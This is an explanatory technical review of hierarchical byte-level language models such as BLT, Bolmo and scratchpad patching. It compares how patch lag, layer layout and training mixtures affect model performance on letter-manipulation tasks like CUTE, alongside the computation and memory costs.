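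The global model, whose 16 layers are twice as wide as the eight byte-level layers, hasn't processed the most recent letters, so the byte-level layers have to handle them alone. That's easy when the next bytes just finish the word "patching", but harder when the next byte depends on a calculation.

Patch lag and the loss of letters therefore affect different parts of a letter task. If a user asks how many r's "strawberry" contains and then writes another sentence, the patches containing the word are complete and the global model has processed them before the answer begins. Patch lag can't explain a wrong count in this case, but a patch vector that lost some of the letters could. Lag matters more while the model is writing its answer. Halfway through "t h a r a", the latest global output may not reflect how much the model has already written, so the byte-level layers have to keep track of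 this.

A model can learn letter tasks despite a short lag. Maliyawala and Lisal trained a four-byte patch model that has to use the previous patch's output for all four bytes of the next patch, and it still learned letter tasks better than its subword counterpart.

### Temporary patch vectors

Zheng and colleagues reduce the lag with temporary patch vectors called scratchpads. After each byte, a small predictor on top of the local encoder estimates the entropy of the next byte. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model pools the current patch's bytes so far into a scratchpad and runs the global model on it. It then predicts the following bytes using this new output instead of the previous patch's output. At the end of the patch, the model builds the usual patch vector from all its bytes and discards the scratchpads.

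In "patching", the next byte might be hard to predict after "p", and again after "patch", where the word could end or continue in several ways. Scratchpads at these two points would make the lag at the eight positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 and 0 bytes, an average of 1.1 instead of 3.5.

BLT uses the same signal to start a new patch. A scratchpad also gives the model a fresh global output before a hard byte, but it doesn't change the patch boundaries. Later patches can attend only to the finished patch vectors, not to scratchpads.

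This saves memory because a transformer stores information about every position it may need to look back at, and a 16-byte patch takes up only one position in the global model, however many scratchpads it had. The byte-level layers still store something for every byte, though. Scratchpad Patching estimates that a model with eight-byte patches needs about a third as much of this memory as a flat byte model, and that its byte-level layers use two thirds of that amount.

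### Results and costs

The main models have about 2 billion parameters and were trained on about 400 billion bytes of web text, code and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of placing boundaries: at fixed intervals, after spacelike bytes as in SpaceByte, by entropy, and with a trained router adapted from H-Net. They used the same basic architecture for all four, so the comparison is between boundary rules rather than the original systems. They trained each model only once.

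The table shows scores without and with scratchpads. The second column gives the average score on eight multiple-choice tests of language and knowledge. MBPP and HumanEval test programming.

| Model | Language tests | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model | 54.1 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Subword model | 55.9 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-byte patches | 52.9 → 56.2 | 28.1 → 31.9 | 16.8 → 17.3 |
| 8-byte patches | 52.2 → 53.8 | 24.1 → 32.1 | 13.0 → 15.9 |
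| 16-byte patches | 48.0 → 54.2 | 18.2 → 27.5 | 10.5 → 14.8 |
| Boundaries after spacelike bytes | 54.5 → 56.2 | 26.5 → 30.3 | 15.7 → 16.6 |
| Boundaries by entropy | 53.2 → 55.3 | 23.2 → 27.2 | 12.6 → 16.3 |
| Boundaries by trained router | 55.4 → 55.5 | 27.6 → 28.5 | 15.1 → 15.4 |

Scratchpads raised every score in the table. The model with 16-byte patches, which has the longest lag, gained the most on the language tests and MBPP, and it ended level with the flat model on language. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this model's gain there is about seven problems, and it still trails the flat model by about one.

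Some of the language gains depend on a single test of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where scores vary erratically. With scratchpads, the entropy model gained 15.7 points on BoolQ, while the model with eight-byte patches lost 3.9. Without BoolQ, the entropy model's average gain shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2, while the gain for 16-byte patches stays at 6.3. The entropy model's small gain makes sense, because entropy patching already runs the global model just before many of the hardest bytes. The entropy model still gained about four points on each programming test.

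Scratchpads also improve predictions of ordinary text. With eight-byte patches, they lowered the error from 0.6691 to 0.6345 bits per byte, slightly below the flat model's 0.6366. In smaller models, with 500 million parameters and a quarter of the training data, they closed only about three quarters of the gap with the flat model.

The extra runs of the global model add substantial computation. With eight-byte patches and scratchpads, it runs once every three bytes on average. Scratchpads multiplied training computation by 1.74 for eight-byte patches, 1.49 for boundaries after spacelike bytes, 1.47 for entropy and 1.41 for the router. All four models still needed less than half as much computation as the flat byte model.

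Some of the improvement therefore comes from running the global model more often. On ordinary text, 16-byte patches with scratchpads take about as much computation as four-byte patches without them. The two models perform similarly, with 54.2 against 52.9 on the language tests and 27.5 against 28.1 on MBPP, although the four-byte model leads on HumanEval, 16.8 to 14.8. The main advantage of the longer patches here is that the global model stores a quarter as many positions.

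Because scratchpads add computation, Zheng and colleagues also compared models at equal training computation. The error in bits per byte was the same or lower with scratchpads for three of the four boundary rules. The exception was H-Net's router, where scratchpads lowered the error from 0.6422 to 0.6382 with the same data but raised it at equal computation. The researchers suspect that the error rose because scratchpads often appear one byte before the router places a boundary. The global model then runs twice in a row on almost the same bytes.

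### Computation or boundary placement?

With scratchpads, the four boundary rules reach similar errors in bits per byte for the same amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the main problem may therefore be too little computation rather than where the boundaries fall. On the benchmarks, however, scratchpads don't always reduce the differences between rules. Across eight-byte patches and the three other rules, they narrow the range of scores from 3.2 points to 2.4 on the language tests and from 3.1 to 1.2 on HumanEval, but widen it from 4.4 to 4.9 on MBPP.

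Scratchpads also change where the computation happens, because entropy triggers the global model's extra runs in all four models. That shared trigger could itself make the models more alike. In a smaller experiment with eight-byte patches, timing the extra runs by entropy generally worked better than spacing them at fixed intervals with the same amount of computation. Running the global model at every byte helped little more on code and mathematics, and was slightly worse on prose than running it selectively. The results fit the view that boundaries matter less once the global model runs before hard bytes, but they don't show that any extra computation would have the same effect.

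Placement matters a great deal on some tasks. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, tested a released BLT with 1 billion parameters on worked solutions to school maths problems. After "16 - 3 - 4 =", the next byte is almost certainly a digit, so its entropy can barely exceed 3.32 bits (log₂ 10), even if the model gives all ten digits equal probability. When only 10% of bytes may start a patch, the entropy threshold is 3.36 bits, so entropy patching doesn't start a patch at most of these results.

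Given the correct preceding text, the model predicted 19.0% of the calculated results correctly with entropy patching at this budget. When a patch started after every "=", with the total number of patches unchanged, it got 51.8% right. The weights and the number of global runs were the same, so the difference comes from where the patches start.

This finding has limits. BLT normally starts a patch at about a quarter of the bytes in these solutions, and it already got 76.8% at that rate. In a follow-up, *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026), Vera Zúñiga reports that when "is" replaced "=", the share of results at which entropy started a patch rose from 19% to 66%. None of the alternative rules beat entropy at predicting whole words and numbers in more than one of six kinds of text.

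Still, bits per byte can hide large differences on particular tasks. When Vera Zúñiga trained tiny models from scratch, adding boundaries after mathematical symbols raised accuracy on calculated results from 7.1% to 24.7%, but bits per byte barely changed (1.654 against 1.640). The same could be true of letter counts, because a model can be sure that a digit comes next without knowing which one.

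### No test on letters

It is unknown whether scratchpads help models work with letters, because neither the main experiments nor the appendices test spelling, editing or counting. Besides the language and programming tests, Zheng and colleagues measured how well their models predict text in 200 languages, and the flat byte model still did best on average.

Scratchpads probably wouldn't help much with letters in the prompt. Once a 16-byte patch is complete, later patches still receive a single vector for all its letters. Edman and Fraser attribute most of a model's ability to edit letters to attention between bytes, and scratchpads don't change how the local encoder and decoder attend to bytes. Scratchpads could help more while the model is writing an answer, because they give the global model an update on the letters written so far.

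The method would make this easy to test, because after training one can change how often scratchpads appear without moving the patch boundaries. Zheng and colleagues did this on MBPP, and more frequent scratchpads generally improved the results. If the same model also did better on CUTE with more scratchpads, patch lag would be part of why hierarchical models fail at letter tasks. If its score didn't change, the more likely causes would be lost letters, weak byte-level layers or a lack of training on such tasks.

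### Drafting past a patch boundary

Unlike scratchpads, which shorten the lag, the drafting method of Kallini and colleagues lengthens it. BLT's local decoder writes past patch boundaries using an old global output, and the full model then checks the draft. The share of accepted bytes therefore shows how far the decoder gets before its predictions differ from the full model's. If the model always picks the most probable byte, the final text is identical to BLT's output without drafting.

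The table adds four-byte drafts and the number of model runs to the results for the larger BLT when it translated French into English.

| Draft length | Accepted bytes | Runs of the global model | Runs of the local decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | – | 308 | 512 |
| 4 bytes | 94.9% | 215 | 534 |
| 8 bytes | 87.2% | 130 | 580 |
| 16 bytes | 69.9% | 87 | 724 |

Long drafts lose more bytes partly because one difference invalidates everything after it, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. If every byte in a draft were equally likely to differ, the three acceptance rates would imply differences at about 2%, 3% and 4.4% of bytes. The decoder's predictions seem to get less reliable as the global output gets older. This is a rough estimate, and the longest drafts also exceed the eight-byte limit on patches in training, so the decoder wasn't trained on outputs that old.

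Code was easier to draft. On MBPP, the same model accepted 98.2% of bytes in four-byte drafts and 84.4% in 16-byte drafts. With the longest drafts, the model loaded an estimated 77% less data from memory.

These results are weak evidence about letter tasks, where the correct answer may be an unlikely string such as "thebreb". Acceptance measures only whether the draft matches the full model, so a wrong letter count would be accepted if the full model made the same mistake.

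## An experiment that varies only where bytes become words

The systems described so far differ in size, training text, patch boundaries and the design of their local components, so we can't isolate the effect of grouping bytes by comparing their scores. Edman and Fraser therefore trained a family of small models that differ only in which layers process every byte and which process one position per word. The flat byte model beat every hierarchical version on CUTE. The size of the gap depended on where the word-level layers were and how common letter exercises were in the training text.

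### Layers that skip most bytes

Each transformer layer consists of an attention module and a feed-forward module. In these models, a byte-level module runs at every byte, while a word-level module runs only at positions marked by whitespace. In "the enemy came", for example, a word-level module runs about three times instead of 14. SpaceByte places its large layers in much the same way, and Slagle describes this as layer skipping that depends on the text.

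Each model is named for the position and number of its word-level layers. The 24-layer Bot₁₈ has one byte-level layer, then 18 word-level layers, then five byte-level layers, so its word-level layers are near the bottom, close to the input. Top₁₈ has the reverse order, Mid₁₈ has three byte-level layers on either side of its 18 word-level layers, and Intl₁₂ interleaves 12 layers of each kind. Bot₁₈ most closely matches the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and Bolmo.

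Edman and Fraser trained 12-layer models from scratch on 1 billion words of general English text and 24-layer models on 4 billion. They then continued training each model in two separate ways, using the CUTE-style exercises made for *Bolmo*. "Pure" training uses only the exercises. "Diluted" training mixes 1% exercises with 99% general text. This is closer to how a model would normally encounter such tasks, although 1% is still about 25 times the share in Bolmo's own training mixture.

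Diluted training also uses a learning rate five times as high as Pure training and batches four times as large, so the difference between a model's Pure and Diluted scores can't be attributed entirely to how rare the exercises are. Comparisons between models trained in the same way avoid this problem.

### Restoring attention or feed-forward modules

The clearest evidence comes from four 12-layer models that all begin and end with a byte-level layer and differ only in the ten layers between. The table gives their average scores on 12 CUTE tasks. The last three Diluted scores were calculated from individual task results and rounded.

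| The ten middle layers | Pure | Diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level attention and feed-forward (flat model) | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| Word-level attention and feed-forward (Mid₁₀) | 0.0 | 0 |
| Byte-level attention, word-level feed-forward | 64.0 | 24 |
| Word-level attention, byte-level feed-forward | 1.4 | 4 |

Mid₁₀ fails completely. Restoring attention for every byte recovers about two thirds of the flat model's Pure score, but restoring the feed-forward modules for every byte recovers almost none of it.

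Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Feed-forward modules usually have about twice as many parameters as attention modules, so running them on every byte probably takes at least a similar amount of computation. But only attention moves information between positions.

To copy a word such as "cow" letter by letter, a transformer needs only two attention layers. The first adds information about the preceding letter to each letter's vector. Once the model has written "c", the second attends to a letter that came after "c", here "o". A feed-forward module at the position of "o" can change how the model represents that letter, but can't move that information to the position where the model writes its answer.

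Mid₁₀ has byte-level attention only in its first and last layers. Those layers are enough for the simplest form of copying, but they leave none for tracking repeated letters or applying an edit. Restoring byte-level attention gives the model ten more layers in which to combine information from different bytes.

The experiment doesn't show which connections matter, though. Byte-level attention passes information between letters, and it also carries the results of word-level modules to every byte. A model whose bytes could attend only to word positions would help separate the two effects. Findings from Wang and colleagues give a reason to test this. When a flat byte model copied a string, attention in its intermediate layers concentrated on a few positions in the source, which several consecutive output bytes then reused. The model therefore did part of its copying through a few positions,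 even though it had access to every letter at every layer.

### What a score of zero means

Lack of access to letters cannot fully explain Mid₁₀'s score of 0.0. A model that always answered "no" would get about half of the containment questions right, but Mid₁₀ got none right after Pure training, even when the question was about words. It evidently failed to produce any acceptable answer.

The ten word-level layers prevented the model from learning CUTE's exercises but had little effect on two tests of ordinary language. After Diluted training, the model scored 61.2% on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical situations, compared with 61.7% for the flat model. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 18.4% and the flat model scored 19.8%.

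Maliyawala and Lisal's patch model beat its subword counterpart on letter tasks with no attention in its encoder and only two byte-level attention layers, both after the layers that process patches. Its patches are short, and every byte in its decoder directly receives an output of the global model. Their scores aren't comparable with CUTE's because the test is different, but the collapse of Mid₁₀ probably depends on more than the number of byte-level attention layers.

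Mid₈ has eight word-level layers in the middle. After Pure training, it averaged 63% on the four tasks that edit letters but only 1% on the matching tasks that edit words in a sentence. If the only problem were that word-level layers hide letters, we would expect it to do better on the word tasks.

Edman and Fraser compared letter tasks with word tasks across their models and found no meaningful difference in the overall trends. They suspect that, for a byte-level model, a word task amounts to several byte-level operations in a row. To delete a word from "the sky is blue", the model has to reproduce the rest of the sentence byte by byte. A sentence is usually longer than a word, so the model has more chances to make a mistake than in a letter task.

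This suggests that the weakness is broader than spelling. Hierarchical models may have trouble reproducing and rearranging exact strings, whether of letters or whole words. That would still cause failures on letter questions, but for a different reason than in tokenized models, which can handle the instruction but lack direct access to the spelling.

### When letter exercises are rare

At 24 layers, the hierarchical design does far better if the model trains on the exercises alone:

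| Model | Pure | Diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model | 97.5 | 55.8 |
| Bot₁₈ | 92.0 | 17.8 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 |

After Pure training, in which the models train only on these tasks, Bot₁₈ scores almost twice as high as the subword model, which has to learn the spelling of each token separately. Bot₁₈'s architecture therefore doesn't prevent it from learning the tasks. It can get enough information about letters from the input to the output, whether through the word-level layers or around them.

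The order changes in Diluted training, where Bot₁₈ falls to 17.8, about half the subword model's score. The flat model still leads by a wide margin. Access to bytes evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage over tokens when letter exercises are a small part of the training. This condition is more relevant to general language models, which aren't trained mainly to insert and swap letters.

Weak general language skills don't explain Bot₁₈'s low score. After Diluted training, it slightly outperformed the flat model on PIQA (66.1% to 65.6%) and on ARC-Easy, a test of school science (48.6% to 46.4%), though it scored lower on LAMBADA (23.3% to 25.4%). These benchmarks alone would give a developer little reason to expect the 38-point gap on CUTE.

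The experiment does not establish why dilution lowers Bot₁₈'s score so much. One possibility is that its six byte-level layers are mostly occupied with predicting ordinary text, which makes up 99% of the mixture, and rare exercises change them too little. The flat model has 24 layers in which to develop the necessary operations. But it also loses more than 40 points, so rare exercises are a problem even without a hierarchy.

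The results for individual tasks again argue against a problem limited to letters. The following averages for the four editing tasks are calculated from the Diluted results:

| Model | Editing letters | Editing words |
|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Bot₁₈ | 15.8 | 6.4 |

Bot₁₈ loses 29 points on letter edits and more than 42 on word edits, even though its word-level layers have a separate vector for each word.

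After Pure training, Bot₁₈ still scores slightly below the flat model on average. About 40% of that gap comes from letter containment questions, of which Bot₁₈ answers 72.2% correctly and the flat model 99.8%. Other hierarchical models either solve this task almost perfectly or score between about 70% and 78%. Top₁₈, which has as many word-level layers as Bot₁₈, scores 99.8%. Such a sharp split might mean that only some training runs produce a reliable method, so a small difference between two layouts could be partly due to chance.

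### The position of the byte-level layers

Bot₁₈ is the worst of the 12 hierarchical layouts at 24 layers after Diluted training, but nine of the 12 score higher than the subword model. The table shows most of the layouts. Scores are rounded to whole points, and most are calculated from the individual tasks. The last column gives a rough estimate of computation relative to the flat model.

| Model | Order of layers | Pure | Diluted | Computation |
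|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24 byte-level | 98 | 56 | 100% |
| Intl₁₂ | 12 byte-level and 12 word-level, interleaved | 96 | 51 | 58% |
| Top₁₂ | 11 byte-level, 12 word-level, 1 byte-level | 92 | 43 | 58% |
| Bot₁₂ | 1 byte-level, 12 word-level, 11 byte-level | 96 | 30 | 58% |
| Top₁₈ | 5 byte-level, 18 word-level, 1 byte-level | 91 | 44 | 38% |
| Intl₁₈ | 6 byte-level and 18 word-level, interleaved | 92 | 37 | 38% |
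| Mid₁₈ | 3 byte-level, 18 word-level, 3 byte-level | 92 | 26 | 38% |
| Bot₁₈ | 1 byte-level, 18 word-level, 5 byte-level | 92 | 18 | 38% |

Intl₁₂ comes closest to the flat model, trailing it by about two points after Pure training and five after Diluted training. It returns to the bytes after every one or two word-level layers, so it can repeatedly combine letters with the results of word-level processing. In Bot₁₂, which has the same number of layers of each kind, all the word-level layers run before the model has done much work on the letters. Bot₁₂ scores about 21 points lower after Diluted training.

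The contrast is even larger between Bot₁₈ and Top₁₈. Both have six byte-level layers and perform equally well after Pure training, but Top₁₈ scores about 26 points higher after Diluted training. Top₁₈ processes the bytes with five layers before reducing them to words, while Bot₁₈ uses only one, which has to gather the spelling of a whole word into the vector at one position. The extra early layers could explain why Top₁₈ does better when exercises are rare.

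However, the advantage doesn't hold in the smaller models. Among 12-layer models with six word-level layers, the version with one byte-level layer at the start and five at the end averages 79 after Pure training, while the reverse arrangement averages 17. After Diluted training, the reverse arrangement leads by a few points, so no rule about the best position fits all these results.

If more processing before the word-level layers does help with letters, the best layout for letter tasks would differ from the one that worked best for predicting ordinary text in the BLT ablations, which had a single encoder layer. Choosing the layout by bits per byte could therefore produce a model that predicts text well but is worse at learning letter tasks.

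### Does attention still explain the gap at 24 layers?

Edman and Fraser also trained 24-layer hybrids, in which some layers combine byte-level attention with word-level feed-forward modules. In three of the four families, the hybrid differs from the version with 18 word-level layers only in that six of those 18 layers have byte-level attention.

This change helps the Bot model most, raising its score from 18 to 40 after Diluted training but by only about one point after Pure training. The Mid model gains about 12 points after Diluted training and four after Pure training. These results support the conclusion from the 12-layer experiment that byte-level attention matters most.

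The other two families support it less. The Top model loses about two points after Diluted training and four after Pure training. In the interleaved family, the hybrid is only about one point better than Intl₁₈ after Diluted training. Intl₁₂ is another 13 points ahead, but it also has more byte-level feed-forward modules. Byte-level attention therefore seems to help when a layout has too little of it in the right place, but adding more doesn't guarantee an improvement.

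Bot₁₂ has as much byte-level attention as the Bot hybrid and more byte-level feed-forward processing, but after Diluted training it scores 30 and the hybrid scores 40. The extra feed-forward processing should not make the task harder in principle. Chance differences between training runs may explain the lower score, but one score per layout isn't enough to measure their effect.

The evidence that hierarchy hurts performance is stronger than the evidence for a precise ranking of attention layouts, because the flat model beats all 12 hierarchical layouts after both kinds of training. An occasional lucky or unlucky run could change the order of two similar models, but it is much less likely to produce the same winner in every comparison.

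### Speed and memory

Edman and Fraser conclude that designers face a trade-off between efficiency and detailed work with characters. A simple calculation shows how large the saving can be. If a model has B byte-level layers and W word-level layers, and a word position occurs once every p bytes, its computation relative to a flat model is roughly:

(B + W/p) / (B + W)

In the English books and scientific papers Slagle used, patches that end at spaces or similar characters average about six bytes. With p = 6, Bot₁₈ needs (6 + 18/6) / 24, or about 38%, of the flat model's computation, and Intl₁₂ needs 58%. These estimates assume equally wide layers and ignore the extra computation for comparing many positions in attention, so they don't measure speed.

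Roughly the same percentages apply to the memory attention needs during generation, because each layer stores information only for the positions where it runs.

Hybrids save computation and memory in different proportions. The Bot hybrid has byte-level attention in 12 layers, so, like Intl₁₂, it needs roughly 58% of the flat model's attention memory. But only six layers run their feed-forward modules on every byte. If these modules hold two thirds of a layer's parameters, the hybrid needs about 44% of the flat model's computation. Restoring attention alone thus improves Bot₁₈ with relatively little extra computation, but it reduces the memory saving, especially in long texts.

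Efficiency does not determine a model's ability with letters. Bot₁₈ and Top₁₈ use about the same amount of computation by these estimates, but their Diluted scores differ by 26 points. Intl₁₂ scores five points lower than the flat model but uses about two fifths less computation, which looks like a much better tradeoff than Bot₁₂'s.

A hierarchical model still has to run its remaining byte-level layers for every byte it writes. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* identifies this as a bottleneck and lets the model predict several bytes at once. How much a hierarchy helps in practice therefore depends on the whole generation method as well as the number of word-level layers.

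Edman and Fraser train models with the same number of layers on the same text, so the flat model uses more computation. At p = 6, the 24-layer flat model uses about 2.7 times as much as Bot₁₈. A developer with a fixed amount of computation could use the difference to train the hierarchical model on more text or to make it larger. Slagle, who compared models at equal computation, found that standard byte-level transformers could need roughly ten times as much training computation as a subword model to predict text equally well.

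Comparing the models at equal computation might not reverse the result on letters. The 12-layer flat model scores 31.2 after Diluted training, well above Bot₁₈, although it has half as many layers and a quarter as much initial training text. But Top₁₈ and Intl₁₂ score higher than this smaller flat model, so Edman and Fraser's equal-data results can't rule out that a good hierarchical layout would do better at equal computation.

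### From small word-based models to BLT and Bolmo

Bot₁₈ has the same general order of layers as BLT and Bolmo, but it lacks parts that may help them preserve information about letters, such as BLT's cross-attention and n-gram embeddings. The n-gram embeddings helped BLT most when it had only one encoder layer, and Bot₁₈ also has only one layer before its word-level layers. Some of Bot₁₈'s weakness may come from overloading that layer.

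Bolmo supplements its single encoder layer with subword embeddings instead, although its developers found that a larger local encoder could generally perform as well without them. Its byte-level layers are recurrent and don't use attention, so its high CUTE score is hard to reconcile with the claim that good letter manipulation requires byte-level attention. Recurrence also carries information from one byte to another, so both results are compatible with the weaker claim that models need some effective way to pass information between bytes.

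When a model that splits text at whitespace writes "t h e r e", a space follows each of the first four letters, so the word-level module runs almost once per letter. Entropy patching, which BLT uses, can join several predictable letters and spaces into one patch. The whitespace results therefore don't show how well the same layers would handle spelling with BLT's patches. They also don't cover languages without spaces between words, since the training and tests use English.

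The pattern of errors also differs. After Diluted training, Bot₁₈ spells only 10.8% of words correctly, while the 8B BLT spells 99.9% correctly without any reported CUTE-style training. Whatever makes Bot₁₈ fail at spelling evidently doesn't affect BLT in the same way, so the experiment alone can't explain BLT's errors on letter edits.

Scale could account for part of this difference. Its effect is clearest in the models that keep six byte-level layers. After Pure training, the Top model rises from 17 at 12 layers to 91 at 24, and the Bot model from 79 to 92. The flat model improves only from 94.0 to 97.5, so both come much closer to it. The layers added to the Top and Bot models are all word-level, but the larger models also saw four times as much text before the exercises, and either change could have helped.

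Greater scale helped the hierarchical models catch up with the flat model when they trained only on the exercises, but not in diluted training, where the exercises were rare. In diluted training, the flat model improved by almost 25 points, while the Bot model fell from about 23 to 18, so the gap between them grew from eight points to 38. The Top model improved from 27 to 44, but its gap with the flat model also grew, from four points to almost 12.

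It is unclear whether this widening would continue in models hundreds of times larger. Exercises made up an even smaller share of Bolmo's training text, so a large hierarchical model doesn't necessarily score low when exercises are rare. But Bolmo started from a capable subword model and was still trained on many exercises.

Some evidence suggests that removing the hierarchy can help at a much larger scale. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter subword model into a flat byte model. Its CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0% when neither version wrote out its reasoning first, but the byte model produced only about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second. They did not train a hierarchical version of the same model, so we can't tell how much of the gain patches would have preserved.

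## Byte models without patches

Flat byte models show how well a model handles letters when none of its layers group them. Wang and colleagues trained flat models that score above 99% on CUTE, while comparable subword models score between 70% and 81%. However, both kinds of model had been trained on similar tasks before the test. A much larger flat model, with no such training reported, gets more than half of the letter insertions wrong, so a model can fail at letter edits even without patches.

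### The blind spot in the subword scores

Wang and colleagues trained byte and subword models in five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. In the byte models, every layer runs on every byte, but only one layer in four uses full attention. The others are Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, like the byte-level layers in H-Net and Bolmo.

The CUTE average rises from 99.2 for the smallest byte model to 99.9 for the largest, and from 69.9 to 80.8 for the subword models. The table shows where the largest subword model loses points. The last column gives the largest byte model's lowest score on any version of the same task.

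| Task | Subword, ordinary words | Subword, random strings | Subword, words in a sentence | Byte, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8 | 99.8 | – | 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 82.0 | 97.6 | – | 100.0 |
| Containment | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Deletion | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Substitution | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Insertion | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Swapping | 18.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

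The subword model can follow the instructions, since it edits the words in a sentence almost perfectly. It can also edit letters in random strings, which the tokenizer splits into small pieces. It fails mainly when the letters belong to an ordinary word, and the seven tasks of this kind account for 92% of the gap between the two models' averages. We would expect this pattern if tokens hide a word's letters from the model.

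### Practice before the test

The fine-tuning data for both families include CUTE-style tasks, mixed with conversations, knowledge questions and school maths problems. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these tasks there were or whether they shared words with the test. Memorized words are unlikely to explain the byte models' scores, since these models also handle random strings almost perfectly. But the results mainly measure how well each kind of model learns letter tasks from practice. Practice also had a large effect on the flat model that Edman and Fraser trained.

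Tests of reading text in images provide some evidence without these exercises. Wang and colleagues connected their pretrained models to an image encoder and trained them on pictures with captions and questions. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 42.4 and the subword model 34.7 on OCRBench, which tests transcribing and understanding text in images. On TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, they scored 55.4 and 50.8. The byte model scored higher on both tests at every size, but its lead was much smaller than on CUTE. In a second series of models, which use only some of their parameters for each byte or token, the subword model scored higher on both tests at the 1B size, with 50.1 to the byte model's 42.5 on TextVQA.

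### Is it the bytes or the computation?

The byte models also process four times as many positions in each training step, which takes roughly four times as much computation at the same model size. With equal training computation, the subword models predict text better. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times over, most of the byte models' lead in text prediction disappeared, so much of their general advantage seems to come from extra computation.

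Computation is a poor explanation for the letter scores, though. The largest subword model has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest byte model. By a rough count, it does three and a half times as much computation per byte of text, even though it processes several bytes at once. Yet it scores 80.8 on CUTE, compared with 99.2 for the smallest byte model.

The byte models also add hashed n-grams of five to eight bytes to each byte's embedding, which the subword models don't do. The convolutions in the byte models' DeltaNet layers cover 16 positions, compared with four in the subword models, but 16 bytes and four tokens are similar amounts of text.

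The byte models also spend the first 30% of their training receiving the average of four consecutive byte embeddings and predicting which bytes the next group of four contains. They then switch to predicting one byte at a time. The two families read about the same amount of text per step in ordinary training, but the byte models read text four times as fast during the averaging phase. By the paper's figures, they would have read about two thirds more text overall.

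None of these differences obviously explains why the subword models fail on ordinary words but succeed on random strings. But Wang and colleagues did not train a hierarchical model on the same data, so their CUTE results can't show how much a model would lose by using patches.

### Summaries near the ends of words

A flat byte model may still process some text in groups of letters. Wang and colleagues studied this by giving their 1B byte model ten phrases, each followed by a copy of itself. Each phrase had six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". They measured which parts of the original the model attended to as it predicted each byte of the copy.

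Attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even when the researchers removed all the spaces or replaced them with other separators. The vectors at these positions apparently summarize the preceding letters, much as a patch vector does.

The model formed these summaries without patches, but its design and training may have encouraged them. Almost a third of its training was on averages of four bytes, and its hashed n-grams summarize recent letters. Because all the test words have five letters, the five-byte n-gram at the last letter of "birds" is the whole word. It would be useful to repeat the test with words of different lengths and a model trained without these additions.

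The attention maps also average over all attention heads, which could hide a few heads that attend to individual letters. The maps show which positions the model attends to, but not what information it takes from them.

A flat model can use such summaries and still access the letters, because the other positions in the word keep their own vectors in every layer.

### Averaging letters in the later layers

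Wang and colleagues used the same 1B model for the experiment mentioned in connection with BLT, in which some layers ran on byte vectors averaged over spans of about four bytes in the prompt. A new span began wherever a 200M byte model had given the actual byte a low probability. BLT's rule is slightly different because it uses the model's uncertainty before it sees the byte.

The tests included CUTE, a test of spelling and editing, along with three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge and five tests with images. Performance stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27 of 28 worked on averages, so these seven layers don't need separate vectors for the letters in the prompt, even on CUTE.

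This is weaker evidence for patches than it seems, because the model could still work on individual letters in several ways:

- **Before the averaging.** The first 20 layers process every byte separately. When the model writes an answer, each new byte passes through these layers, which can look up single letters in the prompt. Much of the work on letters may therefore be finished by layer 21.
- **During the averaging.** Each byte in the prompt keeps its own vector. The averaged layers compute an update for a whole span, and the model adds it to the separate byte vectors afterwards. The bytes of the answer are never averaged with one another.
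- **After the averaging.** The last layer works on individual bytes again.

The averaging also affects little of the model's attention. Layer 24 uses full attention, and if such layers come at regular intervals, it is the only one between layers 21 and 27. Layer 28 also uses full attention, and it can attend to individual letters.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can condense letters after many layers have processed them, whereas BLT does so after one. This fits Edman and Fraser's finding that more byte-level layers before the word-level ones helped when exercises were rare. However, condensing this late saves little computation. If seven of 28 layers run on a quarter of the positions, the model saves about 19% of the computation in its layers, and only on the prompt.

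### Amharic, a natural experiment

Ordinary subword models process some text almost as bytes. Their tokenizers learn few units for rare scripts, so they split most Amharic characters into three single-byte tokens. These models have no patches, so they run all their layers on each of these bytes. In Edman and colleagues' EXECUTE, Llama 3.3 scored 96.4% in Amharic and 75.2% in English. The table shows its scores on letter edits. Chinese is a useful comparison because it is a common language whose tokens average only 1.2 characters.

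| Letter task | English | Amharic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 67.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Substitution | 51.4 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Insertion | 13.5 | 97.8 | 92.6 |
| Swapping | 12.7 | 93.7 | 92.1 |

Edman and Fraser suggest that processing Amharic as bytes may be one reason for the high scores in that language. The original explanation in *EXECUTE* was that a model with little knowledge of Amharic is less likely to write real words in place of the correct answer. Llama 3.3 also scored over 95% in Tamazight and Santali, two other languages that it processes as bytes and that are rare in its training data.

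Bytes alone are not enough to prevent spelling and counting failures. When Edman and colleagues forced English into bytes, Llama 3.3's average fell to 39.4%, and its accuracy at deleting a word from a sentence fell from 96.5% to 3.7%. With Amharic characters in place of the English letters, its average was 98.0%. Other models did worse with the Amharic characters, averaging 85.3% for Gemma 2 27B and 41.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

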